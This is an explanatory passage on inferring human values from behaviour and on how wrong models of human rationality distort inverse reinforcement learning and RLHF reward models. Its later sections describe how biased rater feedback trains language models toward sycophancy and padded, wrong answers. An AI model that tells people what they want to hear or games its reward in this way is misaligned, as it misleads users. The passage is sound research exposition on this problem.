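Here π(a|s) is the observed probability of action a in situation s, γ is the weight given to the next step, and E[v(s′)] is the average value of the situation that follows. The function v gives the value of being in each situation, and it can be any function. With ten situations and three actions in each, there are thirty unknown rewards but only twenty independent probabilities to infer them from, so the ten values of v remain undetermined.

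The gap arises because a person may choose an action for its own sake or for what it leads to. Suppose the member gives tomorrow 90% as much weight as today and goes to the gym 73% of the time. They might enjoy exercise and not care about fitness, or dislike exercise and go only to be fit. The next table compares how they would behave in each case if they gave tomorrow only 50% as much weight as today, and in the week before an operation that would undo any fitness gains.

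| What the member wants, with the sofa at 0 | Next day counts 90% | Next day counts 50% | Before the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise +1, fitness 0, β = 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Exercise −0.8, fitness +2, β = 1 | 73% | 55% | 31% |
| Exercise +0.8, fitness −2, β = −1 | 73% | 55% | 31% |

Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour observed in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount rates in some settings, determines the reward function up to an added constant. In the table, changing either one is enough to distinguish enjoying exercise from wanting to be fit.

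A single environment can also suffice if it ends at a known time, the rewards do not change from day to day, and the person can reach enough different situations. On the last evening before the operation, for example, the member has no fitness to gain by going, so their choice shows how they feel about exercise itself.

The new environment must differ in a relevant way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition under which a second environment does not help. One can often shift credit between present and future rewards without changing behaviour. If such shifts can produce the same altered reward function in both environments, the observer cannot tell that function from the true one. Moving the member to an identical gym would therefore reveal nothing new. Even a relevant difference may be too small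 to detect in practice. If the next day counted for 85% instead of 50%, a member who goes only for the fitness would attend 71% of the time, so an error of two percentage points in the record would be enough to hide their motive.

The method assumes that the person's wishes stay the same between environments and the observer already knows β. Extra environments can partly test these assumptions. If the observer fits a reward function to the first two columns of the table and the member then goes on 60% of evenings before the operation, something in the model is wrong. But no number of environments can rule out the member with β = −1, because reversing both the wishes and the planner leaves every column unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about irrational people in general.

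### Learning people's biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner itself. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or the person is close to optimal.

The researchers tested the approach on twelve types of simulated people, who moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some types were impatient, some looked only a few steps ahead, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the types also made random errors. Using 8,000 examples, the researchers trained a neural network to imitate how these people planned, then worked backwards from behaviour to reward. In one version, the network learned from 7,000 examples with known rewards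 and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. In the other version, it first learned to imitate optimal planners, then adjusted its planner and its reward estimates together.

The researchers measured success by planning perfectly for the inferred reward and calculating what share of the maximum true reward this would earn.

| How the observer models planning | Average over all twelve | Optimal person | Boltzmann person |
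|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 67% | 87% | 9% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 80% | 74% | 91% |
| Network learns, some rewards known | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Network learns, starts near optimal | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Network learns with no such start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation, no learning | 72% | 98% | 9% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighed this benefit, since an exact calculation reached 98% for an optimal person. Their conclusion holds for the people who made no random errors, but for those who did, the exact calculation usually did worse than the learned planners, and it was almost useless for the Boltzmann person.

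The network that started with no assumption of near-optimality shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. It predicted people's behaviour very well but recovered almost nothing of what they wanted. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72% of an optimal person's actions correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. The exact calculation predicted only 26%, although it was the best guide to what that person wanted. Its score was low partly because several moves are often equally good, and a model can predict the wrong one even when it has the right destination.

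An observer can check some of these assumptions. For example, the assistant could offer the member a choice between €5 and €10. If the member usually takes the €10, and the assistant assumes that they want more money, it can conclude that β is positive for this choice. To apply this conclusion to exercise, it would have to assume that the member chooses between the gym and the sofa in the same way as between sums of money. Shah and colleagues call their assumption of a shared planner strong, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. An observer cannot check from behaviour alone whether someone is close to optimal, because the observer would first need to know what that person wants.

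### People who are still learning what they like

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies when an observer can work out what someone like the new gym member wants despite their early mistakes. One of its models is a *no-regret* learner, who may do worse than someone who always makes the best choice, but by an average amount that shrinks towards zero.

An observer can learn this person's favourite option by assuming that the person's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who follows this rule loses at most one unit more in total than the person does. But the observer cannot learn how much better the favourite is than the other options. Someone who goes to the gym every evening might love it or might be indifferent between the gym and everything else, and would count as a no-regret learner in either case.

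Choices are more informative in the paper's other model, where the person chooses randomly according to the Boltzmann formula, using their current estimates of each option's value. Those estimates approach the truth over time. The observer takes the logarithm of how often the person has chosen each option, subtracts the average of these logarithms, and divides by β. For a member who goes to the gym 73% of the time at β = 1, this gives 0.5 for the gym and −0.5 for the sofa, a gap of one unit.

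Early mistakes matter less as the record grows. If the member chooses at random for 50 evenings and then goes 73% of the time, the estimated gap will be about 0.47 after 100 evenings and 0.94 after 1,000. The paper proves that the average error shrinks this way if the person learns fast enough and keeps trying every option.

This result depends on knowing β, because the formula divides by it. At β = 2, the same record would give a gap of half a unit. The observer also has to assume that the person's estimates end up correct. The observer can check whether the person's choices have settled, but a person can settle on a mistaken view of what they like. The paper notes that its Boltzmann model does not fully capture bounded rationality, because it requires people to eventually estimate values perfectly.

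### Intervening to reveal a bias

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines people whose mistakes don't fade with experience. Its simulated user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities. The user learns sensibly from what they perceive, but their perception may be wrong. An observer sees the user's choices but not the results.

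In one version of the model, the user misperceives results at a fixed rate. Suppose 80% of the member's gym sessions go well, but the member recognises only half of the good ones. They will come to believe that 40% go well, and behave exactly like an unbiased person at a gym where 40% really do. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can distinguish these two people from their choices alone, however long the record. The classifiers the researchers trained to distinguish them were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. An observer who could also see how the sessions went could tell the two people apart.

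A user with *confirmation bias* who expects an option to succeed tends to overlook its failures, which can trap them in a bad choice permanently. In one simulation of 1,000 rounds, losses were measured against the reward from always choosing the best option, and the biased user lost 17 times as much as an unbiased user.

To detect the bias, the observer makes the user's preferred option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user learns from the failures and switches, while a biased one explains them away and keeps choosing the same option. A limited number of failures is provably enough to tell the two apart if the bias is strong enough and the user is already confident enough that the option works. In the main test, the calculated limit was 260 rounds, but the two users' choices became 90% distinguishable after 16 when the observer forced them to keep choosing the same option. When they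 could choose freely, reaching 90% took 27 rounds, but the average number of failures imposed on the unbiased user fell from about 16 to 10.

The same test can fail to detect fixed misperception. If a member never mistakes a bad session for a good one, forced failures affect them just as they would an unbiased person. Nobody yet knows whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

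Even a successful test identifies a bias only among the explanations that the model allows. A member who keeps going after 16 bad sessions may be ignoring the evidence, or may go to see friends and not mind how the sessions go. Biechy and colleagues list habit, changing goals and attitudes to risk among the other possible causes of human choices, and they have not tested their method on people. They also say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in real use, and that nobody should fabricate results. An assistant could instead show the member a truthful record of how their sessions went and see whether they change their plans, but it would still have to assume what a good session means to them.

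## How far a wrong human model distorts the values an AI infers

Some errors in a human model barely affect the wishes an AI infers, while others reverse them.

### The gym membership in numbers

Suppose an evening at the gym takes 6 units of effort from the present-biased member and brings 10 units of benefit later. When the evening comes, they give later benefits half their weight, so the 10 units feel like 5 and they stay at home. An assistant whose human model leaves out present bias concludes that the benefit is worth less than 6 units to them and cancels the membership. The member then loses a net 4 units for every visit that a reminder or a training partner would have brought about.

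This error does harm only if the true benefit is between 6 and 12. In that range, the assistant cancels a membership that is worth having. Below 6, the gym is not worth the effort and the assistant is right to cancel. Above 12, the member goes despite the bias and the assistant keeps the membership.

If the effort varies, for instance because of the weather, the assistant can estimate the benefit more precisely. The member goes whenever the effort is below 5, so the assistant infers a benefit of 5. A benefit of 5 explains every evening in the record, so the assistant has no reason to suspect a mistake.

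More data can make the assistant more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose the benefit to the member is 10, the effort is always 6, and the member chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Because of present bias, they go on only 27% of evenings. The assistant's model leaves out present bias, and it considers only two possible benefits: 10, which would mean 98% attendance, and 5, which would mean 27%. A typical evening multiplies the odds in favour of 5 by nearly 11, so starting from even odds, they reach about 15 million to one after a week. More data can't correct the error, because the assistant never considers a benefit of 10 combined with present bias. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) cites Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans's 2017 work on misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning for the view that human models will probably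 always be somewhat wrong.

The assistant does much better if it allows for present bias, even if it misjudges how strong the bias is.

| Weight the assistant thinks the member gives to later benefits | Benefit it infers | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no present bias) | 5 | Cancel |
| 80% | 6.3 | Keep |
| 60% | 8.3 | Keep |
| 50% (correct) | 10 | Keep |
| 40% | 12.5 | Keep |

Any assumed weight below 83% leads to the right decision, although only the correct weight gives the right benefit.

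### Which mistakes a model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors in a human model leave the inferred reward function good enough to use. They assume unlimited data, so the AI infers a reward function that would produce exactly the observed behaviour if its human model were correct. In the gym example, this reward function is the one with the benefit of 5.

They use two standards for "good enough". Under the weaker one, the inferred and true reward functions must have the same best policies. Under the stricter one, they must rank all policies in the same order, including policies that choose at random. Suppose one reward function gives the gym 3, a walk 2 and the sofa 0, and another gives them 3, 1 and 0. The gym is best under both. Tossing a coin each evening between the gym and the sofa is worth 1.5 on average under both functions. That is worse than walking under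 the first function but better under the second, so the two functions meet only the weaker standard.

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of three kinds of change turns one into the other. The first multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The second moves reward between earlier and later steps, adjusting for the discount rate. The third moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

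A human model is *robust* to a mistake if an AI that makes that mistake always infers a reward function equivalent to the true one. Skalse and Abate also require that the inferred reward function be equivalent to the true one when the model is correct, and that the model allow for every behaviour the real person could show.

They apply this test to three models. The first, the optimal model, assumes that people always choose the best action. The second is the Boltzmann model. The third, the maximum-entropy model, assumes that people maximise reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, much like the version Pitis uses.

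| Assumed model | The AI finds the right best policy if the person | The AI finds the right ranking of all policies if the person |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | really is optimal and takes every best action | No case, even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann | takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | follows the Boltzmann formula with any positive β |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | follows this model with any positive weight on variety |

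The optimal model cannot recover the full ranking because someone who always goes to the gym shows that they like it best, but not by how much. The Boltzmann model tolerates far more deviation from its assumptions. Suppose a member goes on 60% of evenings, no matter how much better the gym is than staying at home. An assistant that assumes β = 1 will infer an advantage of 0.4 units, which may be far too small but has the right sign. This doesn't hold for the present-biased member, who usually stays at home when going would be better.

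A wrong β is tolerable only when the AI is ranking options whose values it inferred from the same behaviour, so a wrong β can still mislead the assistant about whether the gym is worth its fee.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong assumption about where actions lead. In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected a small error of either kind to produce a reward function similar to the true one, but left the question for later work.

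### Measuring the size of the error

The later work showed that this expectation can fail. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far apart two reward functions are on a scale from 0 to 1. They first remove everything from each function that makes no difference to the ranking of policies. They then scale the results to the same length and take half the straight-line distance between them:

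d(R₁, R₂) = ½·‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

Here s(R) is the reward function R after this treatment. The distance is 0 if two functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. The two functions for gym, walk and sofa above are 0.19 apart. The present-biased member's true values and the ones the assistant infers are 1 apart, because there are only two options and the assistant has reversed their order. A person who is indifferent between all policies is 0.5 away from anyone who is not. Skalse and Abate say that unrelated reward functions are also about 0.5 apart, but their formula gives about 0.7, so two functions 0.5 apart can still partly agree.

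The distance indicates how much harm the wrong reward function can do. If it is small, an AI that follows the wrong function can lose only a small share of the difference between the best and worst policies. If it is large, using the wrong function to choose between some pair of policies leads to a large loss.

Skalse and Abate use this measure to describe exactly which mistakes the Boltzmann model tolerates. The error stays within a chosen limit if, whatever the person wants, they act just as a Boltzmann person would whose reward function is within that distance of their own. The present-biased member fails this condition because they act like a Boltzmann person who prefers the sofa.

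The theorem about discount rates applies to any human model whose predictions stay the same when reward is moved between today and tomorrow at the assumed discount rate. All three standard models have this property. In every environment where actions affect what happens next, if the assumed rate differs at all from the person's own, the inferred reward function can be 0.5 or more away from the true one.

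Suppose a member enjoys the gym 1 unit more than the sofa, and going has no effect on the next day. The member gives tomorrow 90% as much weight as today, but the assistant assumes 91%. From the member's 73% attendance at β = 1, the assistant correctly infers that going has a total value of 1. But many combinations of value tonight and value tomorrow add up to 1 with the assumed 91% weight.

| Inferred value tonight | Inferred value tomorrow | Total at 91% | Total at 90% | Distance from the truth at 90% |
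|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −8.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| −90 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −181 | 200 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

All four rows explain the attendance record equally well under the assistant's model. If the assistant settles on the last row and someone then corrects the discount rate to 90%, it will conclude that the member is better off staying home. But to choose that row, it has to assume that the member would suffer enormously tonight and get slightly more pleasure than that tomorrow. An assistant that preferred modest values would stay near the top of the table, where an error of one percentage point does almost no harm.

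A similar theorem covers mistakes about where actions lead. Skalse and Abate give the example of a person moving around a grid, where steps sometimes slip diagonally. Two reward functions favour moving right when steps can slip, so the person behaves identically under either. When steps never slip, one function favours moving right and the other left. An AI that is wrong about the slipping can therefore infer the opposite of what the person wants.

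Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the predicted probabilities, and find that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward can guarantee a small distance between the inferred and true reward functions. At β = 1, someone who finds the gym 0.01 units better than the sofa goes on 50.25% of evenings, and someone who finds it 0.01 units worse goes on 49.75%. The two records differ by only half a percentage point, but the distance between the two reward functions is 1. Excluding people with very weak feelings does not solve the problem, because a person might value the gym at 10.01 and the sofa at 10, which is still a difference of only 0.01.

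The loss behind this last result is small. Confusing those two members leaves them 0.01 units worse off per evening. The distance can still be large because it measures loss as a share of what is at stake, so a mistake about a trivial choice counts as much as a mistake about an important one.

These theorems all describe the worst case, in which a single bad pair of reward functions can break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate point out that an AI might do better if people's true reward functions are likely to be simple and the AI looks for simple ones. The true reward function would then have to be among those the AI counts as simple. They recommend using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously, examining the reward functions it produces and combining it with other sources of information.

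### When a better model gives a better answer

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They describe a reward function by one or more numbers, θ, and measure the AI's error as the squared distance between the inferred and true θ. They measure the human model's error by its *KL divergence* from the person's real behaviour, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of each choice's real probability to its probability in the model. The divergence is 0 if the two probabilities are always equal.

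Hong and colleagues also construct a worst case, in which people choose from a continuous range and a human model that is almost perfect everywhere still leads to a reward error more than half as large as the maximum possible. In this case, the person departs from the model only at the exact actions the AI observes. For example, a member who likes to run slowly might have a strange fondness for exactly 12.00 km/h. This hardly affects their overall behaviour, because 12.00 is one speed among infinitely many. But if the AI's only record shows 12.00 km/h, it will infer that the member likes to run fast. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide with the observed actions, and those actions have to be unrepresentative of how the person usually acts.

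Their positive result requires the model to be *strongly log-concave*. Roughly, this means that if raising θ has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. On average over possible data sets, the reward error then has a limit in proportion to the model error:

average of ‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c)·D

D is the KL divergence, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood of the data falls as θ moves away from its best value.

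Suppose the gym is worth 1 unit more than the sofa. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts 73% attendance, but the member goes on only 60% of evenings, so D is 0.040. If the assistant knows that the preference is at most 1 unit in either direction, c is about 0.197, and the formula gives an upper limit of 0.64 units on the error. The actual error is 0.59 units, because the assistant infers from 60% attendance that the gym is worth only 0.41 units more than the sofa. If the model predicted 70% attendance and c stayed the same, the limit would fall to about 0.48 units.

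For the present-biased member, when the benefit is 10 and the cost is 6, the assistant's model predicts 98% attendance, but the member goes on only 27% of evenings. D is 2.36, nearly sixty times as large as in the last example, and the formula gives no useful guarantee. By this measure, leaving out present bias is a large modelling error, even though the assistant's final explanation fits the record perfectly. The assistant cannot detect the error by itself, because calculating D requires knowing what the member really wants.

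Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in simulations. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal or stop at a nearer, less valuable point, with lava in between, and the AI had to infer the goal's value. Some of the simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping and others gave too little weight to the future. As these biases grew, the reward error rose with the model error, but less than proportionally. They found the same pattern in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad whose location the AI had to infer.

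They then recorded ten people playing the game. The players tended to neglect gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and treated it as the true human. As they moved the AI's human model from near-optimal play towards this program, the AI's estimate of the pad's position improved, and small model errors never produced a terrible estimate. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers moved the model straight towards the correct one, whereas a designer who corrects one bias may leave others in place or add new ones.

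These results conflict less with the pessimistic theorems than they seem to. Skalse and Abate ask whether a bad case exists among all possible reward functions, whereas Hong and colleagues ask what happens on average when the data single out one answer. In their experiments, that answer is a single number. An AI that only has to locate a landing pad cannot wrongly infer a cost of 181 tonight and a benefit of 200 tomorrow.

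Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be close by Hong and colleagues' measure and still rank policies in opposite ways. However, acting on the wrong one of two such functions loses little reward at each step. Their other objection, that real data seldom single out one reward function, is more serious because the AI's choice among the remaining functions depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. A designer can narrow the choice by letting the AI consider only a few plausible reward functions. Slightly wrong numbers in the human model will then usually do little damage, but leaving out a bias altogether can still reverse the result, as it does for the gym member.

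### Biases that help when the model includes them

A bias can even make someone's wishes easier to infer. Suppose the assistant knows that the gym costs 6 and that its later benefit is either 10 or 14. A perfectly rational member would go in both cases, so the assistant would learn nothing from their attendance. A member who halves later benefits would go only if the benefit were 14, so an assistant that knows about the bias could infer the benefit from a single evening.

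In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of bias, including random mistakes, optimism, short-sightedness and a tendency to overestimate one's control over chance. In twenty randomly generated environments, an AI watched a simulated person and had to identify their reward function from 64 candidates. When the AI knew the exact bias, seven of the eight kinds could, at some strength, make the reward function easier to identify than perfect rationality did. Many other strengths made it harder, especially the extreme ones.

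A repeat of the test used a simulated driver merging into traffic, whose reward function was one of four. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever speed they liked, so the AI typically gave the true reward function a probability of 25%, no better than a guess. For a driver who planned three steps ahead, the probability was typically 50%, because this driver would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

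The benefit disappears if the AI does not know about the bias. When the AI treated every biased person as a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10, it did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one grid world, a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because they do not look far enough ahead to see a larger one. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice is evidence that they care about the small reward almost as much as the large one, or more. The results look this bad partly because the scoring method penalises confident mistakes heavily, but those are also the mistakes an assistant is most likely to act on.

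As in the gym example, an approximate model of the bias was often enough. An AI that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength usually did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. It also did better when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, treating someone who ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps as someone who gradually discounts the future. Chan and colleagues caution that an AI needs a precise model to gain from irrationality and not just avoid the worst errors. They also gave each simulated person only one bias, while real people have several at once.

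### Wrong assumptions about options and intentions

An AI can have the right model of how people choose and still be wrong about which options they considered. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it will infer that they like bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

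Suppose the gym near the member's home has closed, and the two that remain are 45 and 60 minutes away. The member goes to the nearer one. The assistant infers from this choice whether the member likes or dislikes travelling, starting with even odds. It assumes that β = 1 and that a minute of travel is worth 0.05 units to someone who likes it and −0.05 units to someone who dislikes it.

| Gyms the assistant thinks are open | Probability it gives to "likes travelling" |
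|---|---|
| 45 and 60 minutes away (correct) | 32% |
| 5, 45 and 60 minutes away | 73% |
| 5 and 45 minutes away | 88% |

In the last row, the member appears to have picked the worst available gym for someone who dislikes travelling, so the assistant becomes confident of the opposite of the truth. It would have been less confident if it had known about the gym 60 minutes away.

Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in four grid worlds with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited list, and a robot inferred the person's reward function using a list that was partly wrong. The robot did worst when its list included the best route overall, which was missing from the person's list, and left out some routes the person had. Compared with a robot that knew the right list, its average loss was 2.06 and its largest was 24.7. When the robot's list contained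 all of the person's routes plus the best route overall, the average loss was 0.23 and the largest was 1.6.

Most of the mistakes Freedman and colleagues tested did no harm, and the median loss was zero for every kind. When the best route was on both the person's list and the robot's, a robot whose list was too short tended to be overconfident, and one whose list was too long tended to be underconfident. The losses from lists that were too short exactly balanced the gains from lists that were too long, so they suggest that designers err towards assuming that people had more options. However, they drew most of the lists at random, whereas people overlook options for particular reasons. In a test with a more realistic bias, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and this single misunderstanding caused a loss of 0.67.

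An AI can also misjudge why someone is acting. People who know that an AI is learning from them may exaggerate to make their wishes clear, as in the assistance games that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan examined wrong assumptions about whether people are "literal", simply acting on their wishes, or "pedagogic", acting to teach.

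The direction of the mistake matters, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a literal member chooses their preferred option on 73% of evenings, and a pedagogic member does so on 95%. The assistant starts with no idea whether the member prefers the gym or the sofa, watches one evening, and guesses.

| Member | Assistant assumes | Chance that its guess is wrong | Its confidence in the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
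| Literal | Literal | 27% | 73% |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 27% | 95% |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 5% | 73% |
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 5% | 95% |

An assistant that fails to notice the teaching is less confident than it could be and would need to watch for longer. If it instead mistakes ordinary behavior for teaching, it is 95% sure of a guess that is wrong more than a quarter of the time. For example, if the member spent one evening on the sofa because they were tired, the assistant would treat it as a deliberate message that they want to give up the gym.

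## The rationality assumption inside training on human feedback

An assistant that learns from a member's attendance record has to guess which options the member was choosing between. Developers of language models avoid this by showing people two options and asking which is better. Turning the answers into scores still requires a model of how people choose.

### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) has three steps. First, a language model writes two answers to the same question, and a person, the *rater*, picks the better one. Next, developers train a *reward model*, a program that scores answers, until the answers raters preferred tend to score higher than those they rejected. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and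 Claude among the systems whose developers have used RLHF or a variant.

The second step usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·r(A)) / (exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B)))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. This is the Boltzmann formula for a person with two actions, choosing A and choosing B. Developers apply it in reverse, to infer scores from raters' choices. If 73% of raters prefer A, the formula implies that A's score is higher than B's by log(0.73/0.27)/β, which is about 1 when β = 1. Leon Lang explains in a blog post, also titled *When Your AIs Deceive You*, that with unlimited comparisons and raters who follow the formula, this calculation recovers the value of every course of action up to an added constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

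Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. The scores are then implicit, but Lang and colleagues show that errors in the raters' judgements carry over in the same way.

### What a single β assumes

Developers often leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1 (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*). This would do little harm if every rater had the same β on every question, because a wrong β would then rescale the scores without changing their order.

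The order can change when people judge some qualities more reliably than others. Suppose a gym member asks a chatbot how much notice they must give to cancel. Raters care twice as much about correctness as about friendliness, but they can see at once whether an answer is friendly. To check the notice period, they have to read the contract.

| Difference between the two answers | True gap | Raters' β | Raters who pick the better answer | Gap fitted at β = 1 |
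|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or wrong | 2 units | 0.5 | 73% | 1 unit |
| Friendly or curt | 1 unit | 3 | 95% | 3 units |

The reward model now scores a friendly wrong answer 2 units above a curt correct one, although by the raters' own standards it is 1 unit worse.

Differences between raters also distort the scores. Suppose half of the raters choose carefully, with β = 3, and the other half click at random. When one answer is 1 unit better, 73% of the group pick it, and the fitted score gap is 0.98. When it is 10 units better, all the careful raters pick it, but the random half still splits evenly, so it wins 75% of the time and the fitted gap is 1.10. The fitted scores therefore barely distinguish a 1-unit improvement from a 10-unit one.

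If developers knew who gave each reply, they could estimate β for each rater. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier methods that do this, and others that use a rater's expertise, the time they spent or the estimated difficulty of the question. All of these methods adjust how much a reply counts, but they do not by themselves correct for raters who consistently lean the same way.

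### Raters who favour long answers

Suppose that a correct answer about the notice period is worth 1 unit more than a wrong one, and that length adds nothing to its value. Raters nevertheless find longer answers more convincing, and every extra 100 words affects their choices as much as half a unit of real value would. With β = 1, a reward model fitted to their choices scores the answers like this, taking a wrong answer of 100 words as zero:

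| Answer | True value | Fitted score | Raters who prefer it to the correct 100-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1 | 1 | – |
| Wrong, 200 words | 0 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Wrong, 400 words | 0 | 1.5 | 62% |
| Correct, 400 words | 1 | 2.5 | 82% |
| Wrong, 800 words | 0 | 3.5 | 92% |

As with the present-biased gym member, the wrong values fit the choices perfectly, so more data would not reveal the mistake. Changing β would not fix it either, because length would still count for just as much relative to correctness. A language model trained on these scores gets as much reward for 200 extra words as for a correct answer, and adding words is usually easier.

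Developers could show raters only pairs of equal length. The effect of length then cancels out, the correct answer wins 73% of the time, and the reward model learns that correctness is worth 1 unit. But someone still has to decide that length is a distraction. Some people want a thorough answer, and their comparisons would look exactly the same as those of people misled by length. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this ambiguity.

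The same arithmetic applies to answers that agree with the rater. If agreement makes an answer more likely to win and the formula counts every win as a sign of value, the reward model will give points for agreement. Training on those points encourages *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The human model wrongly treats approval of an answer as a preference for having it. A gym member whose contract has a notice period may enjoy reading that it has none, but still want to know the truth.

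### A separate β for each kind of feedback

People can teach an AI in ways other than comparing two options. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations, as choices from a set of possible responses. Someone who demonstrates a task, for example, chooses one course of action from all those they could have shown. The Boltzmann formula then covers every kind of feedback, but people may be far more reliable at one kind than another.

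Ghosal and colleagues tested whether it helps to estimate β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person decides when to halt a robot. They simulated people moving around small grids where the colour of each square determined its reward. To estimate β, they gave each simulated person a known reward function and observed how reliably the person's feedback followed it. They used four such functions with five pieces of feedback for each, then had the AI infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces.

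When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β gave much better results than β = 1 and nearly matched those from knowing the true value. Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. If a rater mistakenly picks an answer that is 1 unit worse by their own standards, the formula with the true scores gives that choice a probability of 27% at β = 1 but only 0.7% at β = 5. An AI that assumes β = 5 will therefore treat one mistake as strong evidence against the true scores. Underestimating β is safer because, if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best explanations of their choices at any β.

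In simulations of people with systematic biases, a fitted β improved the results for people who were short-sighted or who paid attention mainly to the most intense moments, but it made no difference for people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about their chances. An AI that knew the exact bias often did much better than one with a fitted β. A close fit did not guarantee success. The Boltzmann formula matched the behaviour of extremely short-sighted people well, but many different reward functions matched it about equally well.

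The value of β also affects which kind of feedback an AI should ask for. Demonstrations were the most informative when people were reliable, but comparisons were more informative when people were unreliable, even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback. An unreliable person who can do anything will often do something that reveals little, whereas a well-chosen comparison limits them to informative options.

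In a study with seven people, the researchers made demonstrations difficult by making the controls slip. Fitting β improved what the AI learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the AI chose which kind of feedback to request. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their way of estimating β requires people to adopt an assigned goal. It is hard to see how a developer could assign goals covering everything people want from a chatbot, and people may also judge an assigned goal more or less reliably than their own.

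### A separate β for each response

Horter and colleagues let β vary from one reply to the next. A second language model, the judge, reads the question, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·(θ − D)))

where θ is the point at which β falls to one half and k determines how sharply it falls. In their larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.998, and a choice with D = 0.6 gets a β of 0.002, so β acts almost like a switch that turns suspicious replies off.

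Suppose three of four raters pick the wrong answer because of a bias and the fourth picks the correct one. With β = 1 for all of them, the wrong answer scores 1.1 units higher. If the judge assigns D = 0.6 to the biased choices and D = 0.2 to the correct one, the best fit puts the correct answer 5.6 units ahead. If the judge swaps those values, the wrong answer leads by 7.8 units. In both cases, the D values the judge assigns affect which answer scores higher more than how many raters chose each answer.

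The researchers used two collections of multiple-choice questions designed to trigger biases. The smaller has 205 questions on eight biases, such as *anchoring* (giving too much weight to the first piece of information) and the sunk cost fallacy (persisting with something because of what one has already spent). The larger has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. The researchers reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one, and created the ratings themselves by marking the biased answer as preferred in a fixed share of comparisons. They then trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on the resulting scores.

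The next table shows how often it chose the correct answer in the larger collection. Before this training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

| Biased ratings for each correct one | Trained with β = 1 | Trained with β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
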